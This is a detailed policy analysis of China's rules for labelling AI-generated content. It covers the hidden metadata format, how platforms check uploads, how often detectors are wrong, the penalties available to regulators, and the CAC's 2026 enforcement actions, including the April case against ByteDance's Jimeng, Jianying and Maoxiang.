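The hidden label matters most for copies that have no visible one. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that paying Jimeng subscribers could get unlabelled versions of what they made. The analysis is clearer on this point than the August shopping-advice post.

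### The "AIGC" entry

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if the platform suspects it is |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation service |
| ProduceID | The generation service's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the generation service |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distribution platform |
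| PropagateID | The distribution platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the distribution platform |

When Jimeng generates the ten-second flood clip, it should write an entry like this one, which has made-up numbers and empty reserved fields:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"Jimeng","ProduceID":"JM000123",
"ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"Jimeng","PropagateID":"JM000123",
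"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

No platform has distributed the clip at this point, so the two distribution fields repeat Jimeng's name and number, as a note in annex E provides. If Jianying keeps the entry when it exports the edited video, and the user then posts the video on Douyin, the entry becomes:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"Jimeng","ProduceID":"JM000123",
"ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"Douyin","PropagateID":"DY000456",
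"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

If someone downloads the video and posts it on another platform, that platform would presumably overwrite Douyin's details, because a file may contain only one entry. The metadata therefore shows where the clip came from and where it was last posted, but not any platforms in between.

The values should consist mainly of Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, so Jimeng's operator would write "Jimeng" or a code instead of 即梦. No globally recognised system exists for numbering individual pieces of content, according to *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. An investigator who finds "JM000123" in a file's ProduceID field therefore has to ask Jimeng's operator what it refers to.

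The standard prescribes the text of the entry, but file formats store metadata in different places. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content* describes a guide to where the entry goes in six groups of image formats, including JPEG and PNG. The guide comes from TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, and uses XMP, a widely used system for embedding metadata.

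Companies can also buy the labelling function from a cloud provider. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* gives customers a template for the entry, and they fill in the values. A customer who enters the wrong producer would apparently get a correctly formatted label with false information. A separate setting turns the visible mark on or off.

An inspector can judge the hidden label more easily than the visible one, because the inspector only has to check whether the entry follows annex E. If the April finding concerned hidden labels, the fault could have been as simple as a missing entry, a blank ContentProducer field or two entries in one file. Maoxiang is harder to assess, because a chat message on a screen is not a file and has no metadata of its own.

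### The check on upload

Article 6 of the Labelling Measures requires a distribution platform to consider the metadata first, then what the user has declared, and finally the content itself.

| Evidence | Notice beside the post | Label value |
|---|---|---|
| The metadata clearly declares AI-generated content | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI-generated content | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
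| No hidden label or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | None | None |

In the first three cases, the platform must also write the value, its own name or code, and its own content number into the file's metadata.

The flood clip could get any of the three notices, even though it looks the same in each case. If Jimeng's entry is still in the file, Douyin must tell viewers that the clip is AI-generated. If Jianying has dropped the entry and the user declares the AI content, the notice is "may be". If the user instead chooses "no label needed" and Douyin recognises the floodwater as artificial, the notice is "suspected".

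When a user says a clip is AI-generated, article 6 has the platform tell viewers only that it "may be", which is odd because the person who made the clip normally knows how they made it. The drafters may have wanted to allow for mistakes, or for people who falsely describe real footage as AI-generated. But uploaders have to tag such a clip "contains AI-generated content", so a platform that showed only this tag would give viewers a firmer statement than article 6 prescribes.

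A visible label gets even less weight. If a picture still has AI生成 in the corner but its metadata is gone and the user declares nothing, the platform only has to describe it as suspected AI-generated content.

The rules also don't settle what should happen when Douyin has written a 3 into a file and someone uploads that file to a second platform. The first row of the table does not clearly apply, because the metadata records only a suspicion. The second and third rows do not apply, because they require that the platform find no hidden label. It would be sensible for the second platform to keep the "suspected" notice, but article 6 does not provide for this.

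The other open case is the ContentProducer field. Under the standard, a hidden label should include the service that generated the content, but a platform that only suspects AI often won't know which service that was. The standard doesn't specify whether the platform should then leave the field empty or write "unknown".

The rules also set no minimum for how much AI content a platform must catch. OCPL notes that non-binding guidance covers detection only vaguely. This makes it much easier for a regulator to show that Douyin ignored an entry in the metadata than to show that its detector was too weak.

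### Signatures in the reserved fields

The AIGC entry is ordinary text, so someone could add one to a genuine recording. The platform would then tell viewers that the footage was AI-generated. Article 10 bans such forgery, but the ban does not help a platform recognise it.

According to the CAC's published answers, the reserved fields can hold information about whether the label is intact and whether the content still matches it. Annex F of the standard gives a digital signature as an example of such information.

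To make a signature, the service calculates a hash, a short string that changes if the data change. It then combines the hash with its secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed the data, and nobody has altered them since.

How much the signature proves depends on which data the service signed. In annex F's example, the service signs the metadata, so nobody can change Jimeng's name or content number undetected. But this does not tie them to the picture, so the signature would still be valid if someone copied the same entry into a different video. Signing the picture as well would prevent this, but the signature would then fail whenever a platform re-encoded the video (compressed it again for its own system), even if nobody had tampered with it.

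Jimeng would also have to leave the two distribution fields out of its signature, because Douyin must change them. This is presumably why Douyin has its own reserved field.

The example in annex F is also puzzling because its ReservedCode1 value looks more like a hash than a signature. The value is 40 hexadecimal digits long, or 160 bits, while common modern signatures have at least 512 bits. A plain hash would give little protection, because anyone who altered the entry could calculate a new one. It could also be a keyed hash, which is safer, but only someone with the secret key can check it. The annex is not binding, so companies can choose something stronger.

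A valid signature proves only that Jimeng's operator declared a video artificial, not that it is. A missing signature proves nothing, because signing is optional and most legitimate files may not have one. The signature is also lost if the metadata is lost.

C2PA, the international standard that ByteDance uses in CapCut, is stricter because its design includes signed metadata. *AI Watermarking* (2026) traces it to a coalition Adobe founded in 2019, and mentions SEAL as a less prominent alternative that also secures metadata cryptographically. The Chinese format is simpler to adopt, but it leaves security decisions to each company.

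### Why watermarks are optional

A digital watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can remain after the metadata is gone. But Article 5 only encourages watermarks, and annex A of the standard expressly excludes them from its requirements.

The CAC cited technical difficulty and cost as its reasons but did not elaborate. Metadata clearly takes less effort than a watermark. The flood clip's metadata entry is about 160 characters long, and any platform can read it with ordinary software. A watermark has to change the video too slightly for viewers to notice but strongly enough to survive compression, and platforms need a detector to read it. If ten companies each used their own watermark, Douyin might need ten detectors and would have to run them on every upload.

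Hiding a signal in plain text is even harder than in a picture, which has millions of pixels to hide it in. A short chat reply has only a few words, and changing them can change the meaning. Text copied out of a chat also has no file metadata, but a document file does, so a service that exports a generated story as a file must still add the AIGC entry to its metadata.

The CAC's reasons were plausible when it gave them in March 2025, but difficulty is now a weaker argument for images and video. Several companies' tools now add Google's SynthID watermark to their files, and the best recent test suggests that it survives uploading better than metadata does.

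### Whether the label survives an upload

There is no known published test of whether the AIGC entry survives uploading to a mainland Chinese platform. OCPL calls the metadata layer fragile, because ordinary steps such as converting or editing a file can remove it, but gives no figure for how often it survives.

The closest evidence comes from the foreign platforms Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and found machine-readable signals of AI origin in 15 of them. On 21 September 2026 they posted the files from empty accounts. They later downloaded the files they could and checked them again with four detection methods.

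Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect, which include SynthID. The study gives no exact survival rate, and the researchers could download only Reels from Instagram and only images from X. Still, the result is a problem for a system that relies on metadata, because a platform can read the label on an uploaded file and display the right notice, but then give the next person who downloads it a file without the label.

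TikTok was the only platform that consistently put its own AI signals into the files people downloaded. Article 6 requires something similar of Douyin. Douyin's operator could hardly claim that this was technically impossible, since ByteDance's international app was doing it. It would be easy to test whether Douyin's downloads contain a correct entry, but nobody seems to have done so.

The study also found ordinary metadata, a visible watermark and a C2PA record in CapCut's files, but this is not evidence of what Jianying did in China.

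### How many AI posts platforms label

The best test on Chinese platforms is a small one in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily investigation that was mainly about the trade in label-removal tools. The newspaper generated several sets of jewellery pictures and posted them without declaring that they were AI-generated. Every platform in the test added an AI notice within ten minutes. When the newspaper posted altered copies of the same pictures, the platforms added no notice, even to one that had originally carried a visible AI mark.

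The article does not name the platforms or say how many pictures were used, so it gives no reliable rate. But the contrast suggests that the platforms were good at reading labels and much worse at recognising AI content without them. Experts whom 尹 interviewed gave the same explanation, saying that initial checks rely mainly on metadata because analysing every picture would take too much computing power and slow down uploads. One added that a protected reserved field could still reveal tampering with the entry.

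OCPL's observations are similar. In early June 2026, nine months after the rules took effect, Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. This was not a systematic sample either. China Central Television tested 12 platforms more systematically, but checked only whether uploaders had to choose a tag. A platform can pass that test while missing every false declaration.

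Foreign platforms have been tested more thoroughly. AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits online platforms, looked at search results in June 2025 and found labels on about half of the TikTok posts with synthetic images. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but the sample was only 13 posts. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* reported that only one of the eight told users the video was not real.

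Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, first audited AI labels in October 2025 and did so again in March 2026. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the second audit, in which Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share correctly than in October. The March results appear below beside those of Rijsbosch and colleagues, who checked for a label 24 hours after each upload.

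| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Across all four platforms, the September test found labels on 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. The platforms have probably improved, but Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% may overstate its improvement, because the two audits used different AI tools and in September each tool supplied at most one image and one video. Instagram also places some labels only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. A Chinese platform that did this would probably breach article 6, which requires a prominent notice beside the content.

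IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that many of the failures in the March audit came from platforms and AI tools using different metadata standards. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, for example, labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But in September, YouTube missed its one OpenAI video and TikTok missed both OpenAI files, even though the files carried metadata, C2PA records and SynthID.

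The four foreign platforms labelled files from Chinese companies inconsistently. They labelled five of seven CapCut uploads but only one of seven from Kling, the video and image generator of the Chinese company Kuaishou. Kling's files had metadata but no C2PA record. That might explain the difference, although three of the four platforms labelled the video from another tool, HappyHorse, which had no C2PA record either.

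China's single compulsory format should largely avoid this problem within the country, since every generation service has to write the same entry and every platform has to look for it. The quick notices in 尹's test are consistent with this. The format no longer helps once the entry is removed from the file, and it does not help with content from foreign tools that never wrote one.

Uploading fresh files also makes the task easier than in practice, where clips have often passed through an editor or another platform. To see what viewers encounter, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts using search terms that included "flood" and "war", and examined 500 of them by hand. Platforms themselves had labelled only 33% of the posts identified as deepfakes in sensitive contexts, such as elections and public security. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

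That figure is less certain than the upload results, because the researchers judged by appearance which posts were AI-generated. Pairs of researchers agreed on the main questions in 79% to 98% of cases. They counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so the sample may be missing the most convincing fakes.

### How often detectors are wrong

When the metadata is missing and the user declares nothing, a platform depends on detection software. Error rates for the detectors that Chinese platforms use do not seem to be public. The available Chinese tests cover text detectors for academic papers, which are different products that perform a similar task.

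In November 2026 the news outlet The Paper tested the AI detectors of three academic databases, CNKI, Wanfang and VIP. 锋线视频's *实测两千字纯AI文稿送检，三平台检出率* (2026) reported that, for a 2,000-character text written entirely by AI, CNKI put the suspected AI share at 99.9%, VIP at nearly 50% and Wanfang at just over 24%.

The detectors also mistook human writing for AI writing. 赖 and 杨 (2026) reported in *手写论文也被标高AI疑似率 谁来监督AI检测这把“尺子”？* that a paper written entirely without AI scored above 25% on all three detectors. Wanfang's score for this paper was therefore about as high as its score for a machine-written one, or higher. 齐鲁壹点's *同一段论文没改动，5天后复测检出AI特征* (2026) described another text in which a detector found signs of AI five days after an earlier check, although nobody had changed a word. Detectors had also flagged traditional Chinese medicine prescriptions and people's names.

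These tests covered too few texts to give an average error rate. But they show that a score from one detector is weak evidence against a writer, and they suggest the Beijing Internet Court was sensible to reject an unexplained finding against Tang.

For images, OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-generated pictures but only 55% when AI had altered part of a real photograph. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from models they were not trained to recognise. Both weaknesses would affect a clip like the edited flood video, which mixes seven artificial seconds with 20 real ones and might come from a model only weeks old.

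Even a low rate of false alarms produces many mistakes at the scale of the Chinese internet. OCPL puts daily video uploads at more than 130 million. This example assumes that 5 million of these are AI-generated, roughly the number of AI clips that Xinhua said people made each day in 2025, and that all of them have lost their metadata. A detector that caught 91% of them would find 4.55 million. If it also flagged 1% of the other 125 million videos, it would wrongly mark 1.25 million a day, and more than a fifth of its "suspected" notices would be false. If it caught only 55%, the false share would rise to 31%. The 1% is also an assumption, and achieving it would require a far better detector than the ones in these tests.

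A platform can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more AI content. Metadata avoids this trade-off when it is present, which is a good reason for article 6 to put it first.

Since 2 August 2026, California and the EU have required AI companies to offer public tools that detect content from their own systems. China's Labelling Measures contain no such requirement. Indicator tested the available tools with the human rights organisation WITNESS and concluded in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* that they needed improvement.

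People whose own work gets an AI label often have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let users appeal against such a label. In China, according to OCPL, platforms flag digital artists' work so often that some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove they made it.

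## From inspection to penalty, and the 50,000-yuan figure

A Chinese regulator that finds missing or faulty AI labels can respond with anything from a meeting to the closure of the service. The 50,000-yuan ceiling (about 7,400 US dollars) circulated in connection with the April case matches an amount in the Cybersecurity Law, but there is no evidence that ByteDance paid it or any other fine.

### The steps of a case

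The April case began with an inspection, but a case can also begin with a complaint from the public or a referral from another authority. Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions lets the cyberspace, telecoms and police authorities inspect services and requires companies to cooperate. If the evidence points to a breach, the responsible office opens a formal case. The Administrative Penalty Law, the general statute on how Chinese authorities punish breaches, then normally gives the office 90 days to decide.

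Under the CAC's procedural rules, city and county offices handle ordinary cases, and provincial offices handle major or complex ones in their area. The national office can take major cases that affect the whole country, but it left the April case to local offices. A company of ByteDance's size would probably face a provincial-level office, such as Beijing's.

Regulators often summon a company to a meeting before penalising it. Officials set out what they have found, and the company explains itself and usually promises to fix the problem. The CAC's rules require a written record. A summons is not legally a penalty, so the regulator can issue one without first proving a breach, and the company has little to challenge in court.

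A rectification order is binding but is not a punishment. Authorities must order a correction whenever they impose a penalty. The order matters mainly because a company that ignores it can face larger fines or suspension. For Jimeng, a correction would presumably mean changing how the site labels and exports files. ByteDance could do little about the unlabelled videos that users had already downloaded.

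Warnings and public criticism are the lightest formal penalties. Before issuing a warning, the office must tell the company the facts and the legal grounds and hear its reply. Once warned, the company has 60 days to ask a higher authority to reconsider, or six months to sue.

The April warnings should therefore have produced at least one written decision. Article 48 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires authorities to publish penalty decisions that have "a certain social influence", and a case the CAC announced nationwide seems to qualify. The decision would show which legal provision the regulator applied and whether it imposed a fine.

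A fine also requires a written decision and a law or rule that allows a fine for that particular breach. The second requirement makes labelling cases difficult, as the legal texts below show.

Suspension can mean halting new registrations, halting part of the business, or closing a website or app. In the most serious cases, the authorities can revoke a company's licence. They can also have an app removed from app stores, which stops new downloads but does not necessarily disable copies already installed. Removing Jimeng's app from the stores would not affect its website.

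Regulators can combine or skip these steps. The CAC announced several together in April, and an authority can go straight to a fine or suspension if the law allows it and the breach is serious. The Administrative Penalty Law also lets authorities waive a penalty for a first breach that did little harm and that the company promptly corrected.

### Penalties for responsible individuals

The Cybersecurity Law allows fines on managers and other staff directly responsible for a breach. *Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (Mark and Chang, 2026), a law-firm briefing, puts the highest band for individuals at 200,000 to 1 million yuan. In July 2022, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for breaking data laws, and fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each.

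Probably no one at ByteDance paid a fine in April. Under the two articles of the Cybersecurity Law that could plausibly apply, individuals are fined only if the company has refused to correct the breach, the breach has caused harm, or the circumstances are serious. No account of the notice mentions any of these conditions.

The CAC's usual wording is also evidence against a fine. When it announced measures against Rednote in September 2025 over the content of its trending lists, it used the phrase 从严处理责任人 ("deal strictly with those responsible"). 处理 ("deal with") is broader than 处罚 ("punish") and can include discipline by the employer. The April notice probably used the same phrase. If so, "stricter accountability" in TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) is a better translation than "penalties".

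### Why the Labelling Measures set no fine

Article 13 of the Labelling Measures leaves breaches to the cyberspace, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities, each within its own area. They must act under existing laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules (those issued by ministries and similar bodies). Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations key points* describes the same arrangement in the draft, so the absence of a fine in the Measures dates back to that stage.

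The Measures are a normative document, and article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law bars such documents from creating penalties. A departmental rule can create a fine, but the State Council generally caps it at 100,000 yuan. The four agencies could therefore have issued the Measures as a departmental rule with its own modest fine. They did not explain why they chose the weaker form, but they may have considered the penalties in existing rules sufficient.

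Those existing rules also mostly refer to other laws for penalties. Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions leaves penalties to laws and administrative regulations, and adds only that serious consequences call for a heavier penalty. Under Article 21 of the Generative AI Measures, other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, also apply first. Article 21 itself sets no fine. If none of the other laws provides a penalty, the authorities can give a warning, criticise the company publicly and set a deadline for correction. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

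### The fines in the current texts

The Cybersecurity Law changed on 1 January 2026, four months before the ByteDance notice. The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) records that the amendment raised fines and added article 20, which covers AI. That article supports AI research and calls for stronger safety supervision, but contains no labelling duty and no penalty.

The table shows the provisions that matter most for labelling. It covers ordinary companies and leaves out the special rules for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

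| Provision | Breach | First response | Higher penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, article 61 | Failing to meet network security duties | Correction order and warning; optional fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for refusal or harm; 500,000 to 2 million for serious consequences, such as a large data leak |
| Cybersecurity Law, article 69 | Failing to stop or remove banned information | Correction order, warning or public criticism; optional fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan for refusal or a serious case, with possible suspension or closure; 2 million to 10 million in the gravest cases |
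| Generative AI Measures, article 21 | A breach for which no other law sets a penalty | Warning, public criticism, correction order | Suspension of the service |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions, article 22 | Any breach of the Provisions | Whatever other laws provide | A heavier penalty under those laws |
| Algorithm recommendation rules of 2022, article 31 | Passing on generated content found without a conspicuous label | Warning, public criticism, correction order | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a halt to new content |

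Law firms give different maximum fines under the amended Cybersecurity Law. DLA Piper's *China amendments to cybersecurity law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) gives a maximum of 2 million yuan for ordinary operators, up from 100,000. Mark and Chang gave a top band of 2 million to 10 million yuan. The figures are compatible because DLA Piper's is for general security duties, while an ordinary company can be fined up to 10 million yuan under the article on banned information.

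Neither article clearly covers a generator that leaves out its labels. Article 61 enforces security duties such as protection against attacks, security logs and emergency plans. These duties also include "other obligations" in laws and administrative regulations, but the labelling duties are in departmental rules and a normative document, which rank lower. Article 69 applies only if the content itself is illegal, so it might cover an unlabelled video of an invented flood, which could count as a banned rumour, but not an unlabelled cartoon dragon.

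The CAC nevertheless cited the Cybersecurity Law against ByteDance. *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, an article by Fang Yu on the news site Huanqiu, calls that law the main higher law behind China's rules on online content, including normative documents. This helps explain the citation, but a law can be the basis for a rule without setting a fine for every breach of it. ByteDance could reasonably argue that the Cybersecurity Law does not.

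If neither article applies, the authorities can use article 21 of the Generative AI Measures. The correction order and warning in the April notice fit that article well. They would also fit the lowest tier of article 61 if the local offices chose not to impose the optional fine.

The clearest fine applies to distribution platforms. Under the algorithm recommendation rules, a platform that finds generated content without a conspicuous label must add one before distributing the content further. If the platform refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious, the authorities can fine it up to 100,000 yuan. This provision would fit a case against Douyin much better than one against Jimeng.

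Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), writing in the same Han Kun newsletter as the overview by their colleagues Xie, Ren and Zhou, warned that AI services face severe administrative penalties if they fail to label content, but gave no amounts. "Severe" is accurate if they meant suspension, though it is hard to justify for the fines an ordinary labelling fault could bring.

### Where the 50,000 yuan may come from

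The source of the figure is unknown. No known report on the April case contains it, in Chinese or English.

The main news reports mentioned no fine, but some secondary sources did. StreamingMeme's *China fines three platforms over unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026), an item on a news aggregator for the streaming industry, uses "fines" in its headline but only "penalized" in its text. The item came from Business Today, a Malaysian outlet. Tech Jack Solutions' *China's CAC Issues First Penalties Under AI Content Labeling Rules*, a company blog post, traces Business Today's account to Xinhua, which reported no fine. The post itself refers to "fines and formal warnings", but the only specific penalty it attributes to ByteDance is a warning.

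So the claim of a fine probably came from loose wording in English. Chinese has separate words for a penalty (处罚) and a fine (罚款), but English writers often use "penalise" and "fine" interchangeably. This doesn't explain the amount, since neither StreamingMeme nor Tech Jack Solutions gives one.

Someone looking for an amount in the Cybersecurity Law could have found 50,000 yuan in several places:

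- In the first tier of article 61, it is the maximum fine on an ordinary company.
- In the second tier of article 61, it is the minimum fine on a company that refuses to correct the breach.
- In the first tier of article 69, it is the minimum fine on a company that fails to deal with banned information.
- In the version of the law in force until the end of 2025, it was the maximum fine on a manager at an ordinary company that failed in its general security duties.

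The first of these fits best because it is the only one in which 50,000 yuan is the current maximum fine for a company. This fine was also new in 2026. Before the amendment, a company that broke its general security duties and then corrected the problem normally faced only an order and a warning. A lawyer or journalist explaining what ByteDance risked could well have quoted the new maximum, and someone else could then have mistaken it for the actual penalty.

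That is only a guess, and the original report, if found, could easily disprove it. For now, the figure is best treated as the most that a local office could have imposed at the first stage under article 61, assuming that the article covers labelling at all. A company that refused to correct the problem could face ten times as much under the same article.

### How much such a fine would matter

ByteDance is unlisted, but news reports put its 2024 revenue at about 155 billion US dollars, or roughly 4,900 dollars a second. CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar in its translation of the amended law. At that rate, ByteDance took in 50,000 yuan about every one and a half seconds. If each product had a different operator and each operator paid the maximum, the total would be 150,000 yuan, or less than five seconds of revenue.

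The higher tiers would make little difference. ByteDance takes in 500,000 yuan in 15 seconds, 2 million in a minute and 10 million in five minutes. Chinese authorities would probably not multiply the fine by the number of unlabelled clips either, since they generally treat a continuing fault as one breach. A fine of 50,000 yuan per clip would be a much greater threat to a company whose tools produce so many clips.

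Small companies have paid more in other AI cases. OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a September 2025 case in which people used AI to imitate a public figure in unauthorised marketing. Authorities in Quanzhou, Fujian, fined one company 150,000 yuan, three times the amount that supposedly threatened ByteDance, and confiscated its illegal gains. Although the case involved misleading consumers and does not show the penalty for a missing label, it shows how low the first tier is.

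Jin Xin (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, described a case that is closer in form. A Beijing company's app collected unnecessary information about users' other apps and sought unneeded storage access when people used features such as AI avatars. The cyberspace authorities ordered a correction, gave a warning and fined the company an unstated amount. This was a data case, and personal information laws provide much clearer grounds for a fine. Still, the article lists the fine alongside the order and the warning, so the absence of a fine from every account of the ByteDance case is a little more telling.

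Chinese regulators can impose very large fines when a statute allows them. On 17 April 2026, 11 days before the ByteDance notice, the State Administration for Market Regulation fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan over food safety, according to CMS's *China regulatory update*. The average fine was about 514 million yuan, more than 10,000 times the supposed ceiling in the labelling case. The companies' legal representatives had to pay another 19.7 million yuan, almost twice the highest corporate fine in the Cybersecurity Law. The small fines in labelling cases therefore probably reflect the available legal provisions more than any general reluctance to fine large technology companies.

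The EU has a much higher maximum fine. Its transparency duties for AI took effect on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Under article 99 of the EU's AI Act, a company that breaches them can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For ByteDance, 3% would be about 4.7 billion dollars. This is a theoretical maximum and authorities must keep fines proportionate, but even a hundredth of it would be more than 30 times the highest fine in the Cybersecurity Law. The difference matters to ByteDance because it also sells AI tools abroad.

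South Korea's law is closer to China's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars. A company can be fined directly for failing to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, but it can be fined for missing labels on the output only if it disobeys a correction order. The government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year, so in late 2026 a Korean company was likely to face guidance or an order instead.

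### Whether publicity and suspension matter more

A fine at this level would cost ByteDance almost nothing, so any deterrent has to come from something other than the fine. Mark and Chang suggested that the new power to close apps could be the most effective deterrent in the amended Cybersecurity Law. Publicity is the other possible deterrent.

The argument about suspension is the stronger of the two. A basic Jimeng membership costs 33 yuan, so losing about 1,500 memberships would cost ByteDance as much as the 50,000-yuan fine. A suspension of even a few days could easily cause that loss. It would also give users a reason to try Kling or another competitor, and some might stay there.

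ByteDance also lost an app in April 2018, when China's broadcasting regulator ordered it to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos, because of vulgar content. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Hiring those 4,000 people would have cost more than any fine in the table. The risk of losing an app extends to labelling cases, since the CAC had apps removed from stores over labels in November 2025.

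However, the threat of suspension may be less credible against Jianying than against a small app. Many people use Jianying to edit their own recordings, and closing it over a fault that engineers could fix in days would hurt those users as well as ByteDance. The laws also reserve suspension mainly for companies that refuse to correct a breach or whose breach is serious. A company that fixes its labels when the regulator asks can therefore be fairly confident of staying open. This gives ByteDance a strong reason to obey a correction order, but a weaker reason to label content correctly before an inspection.

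The evidence for publicity is mixed. The CAC seems to value it, since it reports its results mainly in forms the public can see. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives figures for removed content and for the accounts, websites and apps that the authorities had dealt with, but no total for fines. Being named could also worry advertisers, business partners and officials who decide on other approvals ByteDance needs, although there is no direct evidence of this in the April case.

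But the CAC had already named a ByteDance product in September 2025, when it announced a summons, a correction order, a warning and action against individuals over the content of Toutiao, the company's news app. Seven months later it announced almost the same measures against Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng. This suggests that one public reprimand was not enough to make ByteDance check its other products carefully, though it does not prove that publicity failed, because the two cases involved different products and different breaches.

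The effect of publicity also depends on whether customers dislike the fault. A data leak gives people an obvious reason to leave an app, but some customers want AI-generated videos without labels. News that Jimeng labelled its videos poorly may have made the site more appealing to some of its subscribers.

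## Labelling enforcement before and after the April decision

The April notice came during a busy spring for the CAC. Between mid-February and mid-May 2026, it made at least six announcements about misleading or AI-generated content, most of which involved labels in some way. The table lists the main events of the year.

| Date | Announcement | Main target | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Action on unlabelled AI content | Accounts | Penalties for 13,421 accounts; removal of over 543,000 items |
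| 21 March | Plan for compulsory tags on short videos | Distribution platforms | At six platforms: penalties for over 3,400 accounts, removal of over 37,000 videos, tags added to about 600,000 |
| 28 April | Decision on Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng | Generation services | Warnings and rectification orders |
| 30 April | Four-month campaign against AI misuse | AI content and AI models | None at the start |
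| 3 May | Action on misleading "self-media" posts | Accounts | Penalties for over 98,000 accounts |
| 12 May | Compulsory tags on all short-video platforms | Distribution platforms | Since January: penalties for over 68,000 accounts, removal of over 520,000 videos |
| 10 July | First results of the tagging rules | Accounts and smaller platforms | Penalties for over 21,000 accounts; removal of over 241,000 videos; over 1.275 million corrections |
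| 2 September | Results of the campaign against AI misuse | Accounts, websites and apps | Removal of over 5.61 million items; action on over 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps |
| 6 November | Action on AI impersonation of public figures | Accounts | Action on 3,961 accounts; removal of over 47,000 items |

Of these totals, only February's consists mainly of unlabelled AI content. The others include staged videos, news posts without a source, and AI content that would have been illegal even with a label, so adding the totals would not give the number of unlabelled AI items that the authorities found.

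It is also hard to tell how much the totals overlap. The March results are probably part of the January to May total of 520,000, but the February total of 543,000 cannot all be. Similarly, the 98,000 accounts in the early May action cannot all be among the 68,000 that the CAC counted nine days later.

### Whether April was the first enforcement

Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026) dates a set of labelling cases to 12 February, almost 11 weeks before the April penalties. Yonnex Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called the February action the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed since labelling became compulsory. In its headline, Tech Jack Solutions wrongly described the April penalties as the first under the labelling rules.

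The CAC had enforced the labelling rules before February. In the November 2025 labelling case, within three months of the Labelling Measures taking effect, it issued warnings and rectification orders and had apps removed from app stores. Li's description can still be right if the November case was not "major".

April may have been the first time the CAC publicly named a large company's generation tools for poor labelling. The February penalties fell on accounts that had posted AI content, although Digital Policy Alert describes the cases as investigations into platforms. Even this claim about April is uncertain, because the November case involved removing apps from app stores, and some of those apps may have generated content themselves.

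### What the February action covered

The February cases involved accounts on Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat, according to Li. TechNode reported that the breaches included invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fake incidents. Some of the 543,000 items were probably illegal for more than one reason, because using AI to impersonate a celebrity in order to deceive people can break other rules even if the content is labelled.

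Li wrote that the CAC had ordered platforms to remove the accounts, while TechNode referred to penalties. TechNode's wording is safer because platforms can also penalise an account by muting it or limiting its reach.

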